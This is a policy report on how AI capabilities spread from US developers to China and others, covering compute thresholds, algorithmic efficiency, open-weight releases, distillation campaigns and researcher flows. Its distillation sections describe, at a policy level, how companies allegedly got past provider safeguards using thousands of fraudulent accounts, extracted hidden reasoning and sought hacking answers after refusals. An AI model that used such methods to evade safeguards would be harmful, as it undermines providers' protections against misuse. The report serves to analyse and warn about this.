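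The formula assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model, which is unlikely. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of the rated speed. At that rate, the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China could do 10^26 operations in about a day. But no developer could connect them all, and most are in use for other work. China's ability to train a model of that size therefore depends less on its total compute than on how many chips one company can bring together and spare for a few months.

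Compute is a worse guide to changes in the lag, which matter most for a warning. In the data of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, China's share of the world's AI compute fell from about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 to 15 per cent in March 2025. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and then shortened. An analyst watching only China's share would have expected the lag to keep growing. The researchers doubt that the early share was so high, because their data were sparse, but the figures still contained no sign of a faster catch-up.

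A follower can also close the gap completely on tasks where the leader has little room left to improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. The mathematics benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 may be similar, since both models scored above 95 per cent. Models still have room to improve at hacking, so the leader's extra compute still gives it an advantage there.

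### How fast the requirement falls

The strength of the access effect depends on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls by a factor of about six each year. They first measured how much capability extra compute added, using families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They then attributed any improvement across the field that compute could not explain to better methods.

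Their estimate depends heavily on which model family they use. The estimated yearly fall is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and each family has only four models. Allowing for this and for statistical error, the estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold. When they look at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

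The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the smallest training run that had reached each level of a capability index by a given date. The median fall in the size of that run across levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

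A critic commenting on the full post saw a sign that the method is unreliable in its detailed results, which ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. Newer models may also score higher partly because they were trained with the benchmarks in mind, which would exaggerate the fall. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall for the level of one recent DeepSeek model.

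Older estimates are closer to threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several, including a 2024 study of 231 language models in which the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
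| 2024 study of 231 models | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing model | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can learn from earlier models, so it should need less compute than one working from scratch. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for warnings about diffusion. About tenfold seems a better working figure than the older threefold, though the evidence can't rule out threefold or thirtyfold.

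Followers may still find it hard to overtake the leader. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If other advances work the same way, the developer with the most compute gains most from each one. A separate Epoch AI survey, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A country with few chips is less likely to make such an advance itself, though it can adopt one that others have found.

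### Why a fixed alarm goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and officials set an alarm for any foreign training run above that number. The table shows how many operations the same capability would need later. The figures in brackets are the number of H100s that could do the work in 90 days.

| Yearly fall | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
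| 3-fold | 10^26 (32,000) | 3.3 × 10^25 (11,000) | 1.1 × 10^25 (3,600) |
| 6-fold | 10^26 (32,000) | 1.7 × 10^25 (5,400) | 2.8 × 10^24 (900) |
| 20-fold | 10^26 (32,000) | 5 × 10^24 (1,600) | 2.5 × 10^23 (80) |

After a year at even the slowest of these rates, a developer could reproduce the capability with a third of the compute that would set off the alarm. After two years at the sixfold rate, it would need only about 900 H100s, well below the roughly 2,400 chips that Chinese engineers planned to use in Malaysia. If compute per dollar also rises 1.5-fold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall to about $5 million after two years at the threefold rate and just over $1 million at the sixfold rate.

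A fixed compute threshold would miss copies of an old capability that use little compute, and it would also produce more and more false alarms about large models that may be unremarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts only two public models that had used more than 10^26 operations by April 2025, and forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

Lawmakers have faced the same problem with compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The Act allows this threshold to be updated but has no formula for doing so, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and some experts want to raise it to 10^26. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. A single threshold can't both keep regulators'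 attention on the few largest models, which requires raising it, and continue to cover a particular danger, which requires lowering it.

Officials could lower the alarm threshold automatically each year, but they would have to choose a rate. After two years, the threefold and twentyfold rates give thresholds that differ by a factor of 44. It would be safer to reset the threshold whenever a smaller model reaches the capability, using that model's compute as the new starting point. The reset would still come late if the smaller model were secret.

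Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that most frontier AI rules are based on the assumption that capability comes from ever larger pretraining runs. Reasoning models get part of their ability from compute used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A country could improve its results by running a model for longer on each question, without another large training run.

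### From chips to a released model

The warning time depends on the stage at which a watcher first notices something. The first building at Huawei's Horinger site began operating 20 months after land clearing started, and Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei sold the chips about four months before a building opened. If all of Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100e worked on one training run, they would need about five weeks to do 10^26 operations. Developers then test a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

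Together, these durations come to between six and seven months from the sale of the chips to the release of a model, or about 23 months from the start of land clearing. A three-month training run would raise the first figure to over eight months. According to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, the duration of the largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The overall estimates are rough, because they combine cases from different companies and leave out the experiments before a final training run. A developer that rented a working cluster could skip the first four months and release a model in under three.

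This makes chip sales harder to use as a warning. If a Chinese developer ordered chips on the day an American model came out, buying and installing them, then training and testing a model, would take about as long as China's average lag. That would leave almost no time to work out how to build the model. Developers that match American models within seven months are therefore probably using chips they bought before the American release. At the time of those purchases, nobody could have told from them which model the chips would be used to match.

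Very large clusters give a longer warning, but they show only what their owner is able to train, not when it will do so. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the largest company clusters consistently had ten times the speed that the largest known training runs required. Cluster speed was tripling each year, so a cluster big enough for a record training run existed about two years before the run.

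### Training chips and running chips

Measuring chips by arithmetic speed can also be misleading about which tasks they suit. During training, a chip processes many pieces of text together, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's weights from memory. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each one. The chip can serve several users with each read, but memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does.

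The clearest example is the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for the Chinese market, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, and counts them as 224,000 H100 equivalents. But it considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute would rise from 2.8 million H100 equivalents to about 4.1 million.

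Developers train reasoning models partly by having them write many trial answers and rewarding the good ones, so training these models involves some of the same work as serving users. H20s can do much of that writing. A count in H100e may therefore understate what H20s add to training as well, though probably by less than it understates their value for serving users.

An analyst who wants to know how widely a country could use AI should measure the memory speed of its chips as well as their arithmetic speed. This matters especially to military planners, because a country with enough chips to run a million copies of a slightly older model may be more dangerous than one with the best model and few chips to run it on.

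Arithmetic speed remains a good measure of whether a country could train the next frontier model. A training run of 10^27 operations in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, four times the estimated computing power at Horinger. Satellite analysts would probably notice a new cluster of that size. A country without one would struggle to keep up with the leaders unless its methods were much more efficient than theirs.

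If last year's model took 10^26 operations to train and matching it now takes a sixth as many, about 5,400 H100s could do it in three months. China has hundreds of times that many, so its total computing power could stay flat or even fall in the months before a Chinese developer caught up.

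## What do model releases and copying reveal, and when?

If a country's developers can catch up while its computing power stays flat, the models themselves may give better warning than computing power does. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights, shows that a capability is possible, and analysts can then measure how long other countries take to match it. An open-weight release ends that lag for every country that can run the model.

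In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a closed model, only to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cyber security analyst who described China as "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Rivals now knew that a model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself, but they couldn't query Mythos Preview. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available in June, so rivals could also try to collect its answers. Rivals probably catch up sooner after a general release than after a limited preview, though there are too few cases to measure the difference.

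With an open-weight model, defenders' useful warning time runs from the announcement until the weights can be downloaded. As Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity*, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July at the latest. That gave defenders up to 11 days. The British and American test results came out on 23 July, when at most four of those days remained. Eleven days is enough to fix the most serious known flaws in a network, but not to replace old systems.

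Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people could run it at home. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Five standard servers, with 40 chips in total, would be enough and would cost about $1.4 million. Forty chips is under a thousandth of what a frontier training run needs, and fewer than the 56 that C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutions buying in about half a year. Almost any government could afford the servers, as could a well-funded criminal group that rented them.

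Kimi K3 may also be more useful to attackers than its test scores indicate. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions refuse many hacking requests. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resisting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker without special access could therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a better American model. For cyber defenders, this means that dangerous capabilities may spread before any Chinese model matches the American frontier.

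### What a release discloses

Developers of open-weight models often publish technical reports on how they built them, and anyone can count the parameters in the file. This helps outsiders estimate how much compute a capability takes. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, a figure it rates "likely", and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which it rates only "speculative". Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the ECI, with about an eleventh of the compute if both estimates are right. Officials who had set a warning threshold at GPT-5's level of compute would have good reason to lower it.

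The compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 may understate what a third country would need to train a similar model. If Moonshot trained it partly on American models' answers, the estimate leaves out the work that went into producing those answers. American agencies similarly call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation.

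These disclosures would become rarer if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. In May 2026 Anthropic thought they were moving in that direction. Epoch AI's table supports this for Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus are available only through an API. But Z.ai and Moonshot published the weights of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 in the first four months of 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open model in July. If the leading Chinese developers closed their models, a Chinese match to an American model would no longer mean that every other country had a matching model too.

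### What downloads do not prove

Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, publish download counts. In September 2025, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on such sites had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January. The increase looks especially large because it is measured from the month when DeepSeek released R1 and became famous.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated system may fetch the same files every time it restarts, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to many customers. The count doesn't show whether anyone ran the model, in which country, or how good the model is. In the same evaluation, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. People may have downloaded DeepSeek's models to run them on their own machines, or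 out of curiosity.

Derivatives are better evidence of skill. A derivative is a new model made by changing the weights of a published one, for example by training it further on medical records. Whoever made it had chips, data and some expertise. However, many derivatives are only compressed copies, and a military laboratory would be unlikely to upload its own. Excluding compressed copies and counting the rest by the developer's country would partly indicate a country's absorptive capacity, but mostly that of its hobbyists, universities and start-ups.

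Each country's share of use is even harder to interpret, because a developer can raise it by giving a model away. Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, then extended the trial, and many foreign developers used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that Xiaomi may have wanted their conversations for distillation. Whatever the motive, a chart of national shares would have shown the use during the free trial as a Chinese advance.

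Some of the recorded use may be of a different model from the one named. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected customers' requests. If this is true, surveys counted some use of Claude as use of Chinese models, and anyone testing a Chinese model through its developer's API might have partly tested an American one. Testers can rule this out by running the downloaded weights themselves.

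Download counts cannot provide early warning of a capability's arrival, because nobody can download a model before its release. They may still provide early warning of wide use, which takes longer. A cyber defender could also watch for derivative models trained specifically for hacking, which might appear before the first attacks that use them.

### Traces in a provider's logs

Distillation can give much earlier notice, but only to the company whose model is the target. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes variations of an otherwise ordinary request for help with data analysis arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts may also share payment methods and synchronize their requests. Anthropic says it traced campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses and other technical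 records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with three Chinese companies through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are based on those counts and on the assumption that the campaigns ran throughout each period.

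| Company | February count | September count | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
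| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic strengthened its detection software between the two counts. The companies' counts also cover periods of different lengths, which distorts comparisons between them. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

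A large count of exchanges doesn't necessarily mean that a company obtained a lot of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had. Moonshot forwarded customers' requests for Claude to answer, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of the results. The counts also miss some distillation. SenseTime, another accused company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and those conversations would look like normal use in Anthropic's logs.

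Relying on volume alone would also produce false alarms. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese company that used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. The company sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks through large numbers of throwaway accounts. That is about 170,000 a day, close to Zhipu's rate. A simple alarm for heavy traffic from coordinated accounts would have flagged both, and telling them apart requires looking at the content of the requests.

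The content of the requests can also reveal which skill a rival wants, which is a more specific warning than any chip shipment could give. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu allegedly collected solutions to hacking puzzles from another American company's best model, after safeguards had blocked its attempts to get them from Fable 5. The requests don't show whether Zhipu succeeded in copying the skill.

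Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. A provider that saw such a shift could infer that a competitor was still collecting data and that the competitor's own model was probably some way from release.

Alibaba's traffic may also be an early warning of a model it has not yet released. Anthropic says the campaign helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May, so most of the exchanges counted between May and July came too late for it. Alibaba may have used them to improve later versions or may be saving them for its next model.

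The public learns of all this much later. Anthropic published its count for Moonshot in September, about eight weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and its count for Xiaomi at least four months after that campaign's traffic. Anthropic's February report on MiniMax was unusually quick.

### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation. It has also consistently supported restrictions on exports to China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, and it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Without distillation, the rapid progress of Chinese developers would be harder to reconcile with the claim that chip controls work. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distillation campaigns of this kind are illegal.

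Outsiders can't check the counts because the logs are private. Still, Anthropic admits several embarrassing things, including that Chinese companies got past its protections and extracted reasoning it had tried to hide, and that Alibaba quickly moved to a second set of accounts after a ban. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek since early 2025. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but it is much less clear how much it improved the Chinese models.

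The US government's account is a weaker source of dates. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and after both R1 and its May update. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of V3, such as V3.2 in December.

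The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Anthropic had shut off access for part of that time, so the data could have helped only with the last stages of training. That could still matter, because Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But the only distillation attempt on Fable in Anthropic's September report is Zhipu's, and the requests that Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have other evidence, perhaps from cloud companies that resell Claude.

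China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of double standards. Its spokesperson said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. That may be a fair point about distillation in general, but it doesn't answer the allegations of fraudulent accounts and forwarded customer data.

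AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba also did not immediately respond about Anthropic's figures. Without detailed replies from the companies, outsiders have only one side's account of individual campaigns.

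### Does copying explain Kimi K3's hacking scores?

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 looks stronger on general tests than on hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a set of answers collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming but few attacks. A model trained on those answers could match American models on ordinary benchmarks without learning to exploit software. Zhipu's failure to get hacking answers from Fable 5 fits this explanation.

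Anthropic's own research, however, found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. The company has an interest in making distillation sound dangerous, and it doesn't say how large the effect is, so a distilled model could gain some hacking ability and still be well short of the original.

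CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek raises a more serious problem for The Decoder's explanation, because it found the widest gaps in hacking and software engineering. Safeguards don't block ordinary programming questions, and Anthropic says coding was among the skills that distillers wanted most. Blocked answers therefore can't explain the software gap, and whatever does explain it might account for much of the hacking gap too. Chinese developers may have had less compute for training models on long tasks, or fewer good exercises to train them on.

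The difference between general and hacking performance may also be smaller than the scores suggest. Moonshot chose which general benchmarks to publish, and none of them tested hacking. Kimi K3's general lag of about four to five months on the ECI is not clearly shorter than the four to seven months that UK AISI estimated for open models in hacking.

In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, credited Kimi K3 mostly to talent, infrastructure and resources. But she also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject, a view close to The Decoder's. Distillation may well have contributed to Kimi K3's uneven results, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

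GLM-5.3 offers a test of this idea. If Zhipu did collect hacking answers for it, and distillation is what limits Chinese models in this area, its hacking scores should have risen much more than its general scores since GLM-5.2. Equal improvement would suggest that blocked answers were never the main obstacle. Results from one model would not be conclusive, because Zhipu could also have improved its hacking training in other ways.

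### When a government withdraws access

Restrictions can also reverse the spread of a capability. The June 2026 order required a licence for any foreign user, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, companies and public bodies in allied countries got no notice and had no claim under their contracts. They had been able to use Fable 5 for three weeks at most.

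A record of which countries had access to a capability would therefore have to include when they lost access as well as when they gained it. In this case the loss was temporary, since by September Anthropic was describing Fable as its top generally accessible model. Access may also continue despite a legal ban. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, yet it attributes 190 million exchanges to Chinese companies.

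The order showed that American officials thought the models' abilities were worth keeping from foreigners, but it is weak evidence of how close other countries were. A government might restrict a model because it thinks rivals are about to catch up and wants to slow them down, or because it thinks they are far behind and wants to keep them there.

Over a longer period, a restriction may encourage the spread it is meant to prevent. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access, share computing capacity with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. They doubt that most could train frontier models, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90 per cent of the necessary computing power. The quickest response for most governments would be to download a Chinese model. A jump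 in downloads of Chinese models in allied countries after an American restriction would be a sign that governments were doing this, provided the sharing sites published figures by country.

### Who sees each signal first

In the table, "notice" means warning of a capability's arrival in another country, except in the last row, where it means warning of the capability's loss. The first row is based on the 15 matches to record-setting American models since 2023.

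| Signal | Who sees it first | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| General release of a closed model | The developer, then the public | 4 to 18 months before a Chinese match |
| Announcement of an open-weight model | The developer, then the public | Up to 11 days for Kimi K3 |
| Publication of the weights | Everyone | None, because this is the arrival |
| Downloads and derivatives | The sharing site, then the public | None for access, perhaps some for wide use |
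| Distillation traffic | The provider of the copied model | Probably weeks or months, if the provider recognises it |
| Order restricting a model | The government that issues it | Little or none for users |

Distillation traffic is the only one of these signals that is both early and specific, but even the provider sees only part of it, because Chinese developers spread their requests across several American companies, cloud platforms and resellers. The agencies therefore recommend that these businesses share what they find. They also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If that works, the same volume of traffic will transfer less capability, so a count of exchanges will overstate the threat.

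The published counts can't yet serve as a regular indicator, because they cover periods ranging from 14 days to three months and Anthropic publishes them only when it chooses. If every provider reported monthly figures, using the same definition of an exchange and separate totals for hacking and biology, analysts could see whether the traffic rises before a Chinese release. Providers could give the figures to a government agency in confidence if they feared that publication would help distillers avoid detection.

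## What do researchers' careers and military purchases show about a country's ability to use AI?

Two countries can download the same open-weight model and get very different results. One may have engineers who can retrain it on local data, connect it to existing software and notice when it is wrong, while a ministry in the other tries it as a chatbot for a few months and then drops it. Results from chips also vary, since some of the models that Mertens and colleagues compared used compute far more efficiently than others.

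Absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, absorb and apply outside knowledge, probably accounts for much of this difference. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made the term standard in a 1990 paper, argued that a company's absorptive capacity depends on what it already knows, so a company that does its own research learns more from other people's research. If the same holds for countries, one with many trained people should match a foreign model sooner after it receives chips or a method is published. Analysts can't observe absorptive capacity directly, so they look at where trained researchers work and what armed forces buy.

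### Cost, organisation and ordinary skills

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and a lot of organisational change. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but its navy long used them mainly to support battleships. The US Navy reorganised around them and got far more out of them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but older militant groups with settled habits were slower to adopt it than new ones.

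Even an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3 is cheap to run by military standards. Horowitz's theory suggests that the main obstacle to adopting such models will be organisational change, and that small new groups, including criminal ones, may adopt them faster than large armies. Most countries, however, lack the money and chips to train a frontier model.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, applies a related idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gained more from spreading technologies such as electricity through many industries, which took decades, than from inventing them first. Spreading them required many engineers with ordinary skills. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States had more people who could put machine tools to work in all kinds of factories, and it became the leading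 economy.

If Ding is right, the number of star researchers in a country is a poor guide to how widely it will use AI. The number may still help predict who can build a frontier model, because that takes a few hundred specialists. Ding's history may apply less well to AI, since people can instruct a language model in plain words and so may need less training than they would to use a machine tool. But connecting a model to a hospital's records or an army's radios still takes engineers.

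### Following researchers through their papers

Studies of where researchers go usually start with a conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, built its Global AI Talent Tracker from NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective conferences in the field. It picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). It recorded the country of each author's first degree (a rough guide to origin), their graduate school and their employer.

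The tracker assigned each employer to the country where it is headquartered, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would apparently count as working for an American institution. Yet a move from there to a Chinese company in the same city could transfer know-how without anyone crossing a border.

The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) repeated the exercise with almost 4,000 authors of 600 papers at NeurIPS 2025.

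| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | 51% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | About a third | 58% | 68% |

China's gain came from producing more researchers and keeping more of them. MacroPolo had earlier estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese authors from the previous decade were outside China, most of them in the United States.

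However, the table probably exaggerates the shift. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. Researchers who join these companies and stop publishing drop out of the conference sample even if they stay in America. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while companies continued to build nearly all the leading models.

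Sheehan and Zhuang avoid this problem by following the same people over time. Of the 675 authors from 2019, 100 had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at an American institution. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The Economist, which sampled a new set of authors each time, found that the share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned home rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Both results can be true if established researchers mostly stay in America while more recent graduates go home.

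One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Three years later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data. Five of the other returners became professors. Only 10 per cent left on average over six years, but they included the founder of one of the United States' closest competitors. In 2023 an analyst could have seen that Yang was a very good researcher, but could not have predicted that his company would do better than the many others founded that year.

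### Would researcher data have given warning of DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is the best test case because its R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to look up the 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers. They found past affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

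Counting only Chinese researchers who returned from the United States would have missed most of this team. Of its 201 researchers, 49 had held American affiliations. Fifteen of those 49 still had them in 2025, so at most 34 had returned, about a sixth of the team. The 49 had been spread across 65 American institutions in 26 states, so no single university was likely to notice a pattern.

The home-grown share is probably even higher than these figures. Many Chinese researchers share a name, so OpenAlex can credit one person's papers to another and give foreign affiliations to people who may never have lived abroad. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, the drug company Pfizer, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants. For one member of the core team, it lists eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an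 optics society. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published biographies describe a career spent in China.

They also weaken another of Zegart and Johnston's conclusions, that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had assumed. The authors averaged 61 publications each, but the median was 24, and a few records that merge several people could greatly raise the average. Almost a quarter of the people credited on the V3 paper labelled data or worked in business and compliance rather than doing research.

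Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and describes the team behind R1 as entirely educated in China, which would be wrong if even a few of the American university records are accurate. The Economist makes the narrower claim that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. This could be true even if some of them spent a year abroad as visitors.

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors of seven papers, including those on V3.2 and V4. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only ever had Chinese ones, a proportion that had barely changed since the first study. But the number with no known affiliation rose from 22 to 85, nearly a quarter of the total. Zegart and Johnston thought most of the people without institutional data in the first study were junior. If that is still so, the 53.5 per cent figure leaves out many of the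 people least likely to have worked abroad.

The share of Chinese graduates who stay in China would have been a better indicator than the number who return. It had reached 58 per cent by 2022, more than two years before R1. However, that figure comes from The Economist, and according to Sheehan and Zhuang, the 2022 edition of the tracker reported that more Chinese researchers were staying but did not give the share. Even if it had, a slow rise over several years would have suggested only that some Chinese company would probably do well at some point.

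DeepSeek's author lists were a more specific sign. Its first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors, and its second, in May, had 156. Most of the increase came from a change in who got credit rather than a larger team. The first paper had named 53 business, compliance, design and data-labelling staff without counting them as authors. If the original 86 all worked in research and engineering, that group grew to about 105 in May and 148 in December, when DeepSeek released V3, the first Chinese model to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

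The May figure therefore showed seven months in advance that DeepSeek was adding researchers quickly. This is a weak warning, because many AI companies were hiring that year and most did not catch up with their competitors. To judge how weak, an analyst would need the same counts for every Chinese developer that published papers, including those that did not catch up.

Zegart and Johnston describe studying abroad and then returning as part of a "state-aligned mobility model", which is more than their data can support. A list of affiliations contains dates and places but no motives, and they concede elsewhere that intent is hard to determine. The recent returners whom The Economist interviewed talked about jobs, interesting work and being near their families. Motives matter for a warning because a government programme might bring many people back at once, while family reasons would produce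 a steadier flow.

### Net flows and missing countries

The AI Index's counts of people moving between countries have a more basic gap, because they come from Zeki, a data company whose dataset leaves out China. The counts can show that the United States is attracting fewer people, but not whether the people it no longer attracts are in China.

The AI Index measures net flow, which is the number of researchers and inventors arriving in a country minus the number leaving. For the United States, this fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web summary of the same chapter, instead reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017. But net flow can also fall because more people leave while arrivals stay the same. The two causes would mean different things for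 the spread of capabilities because, of the two, only departures carry know-how out of American laboratories.

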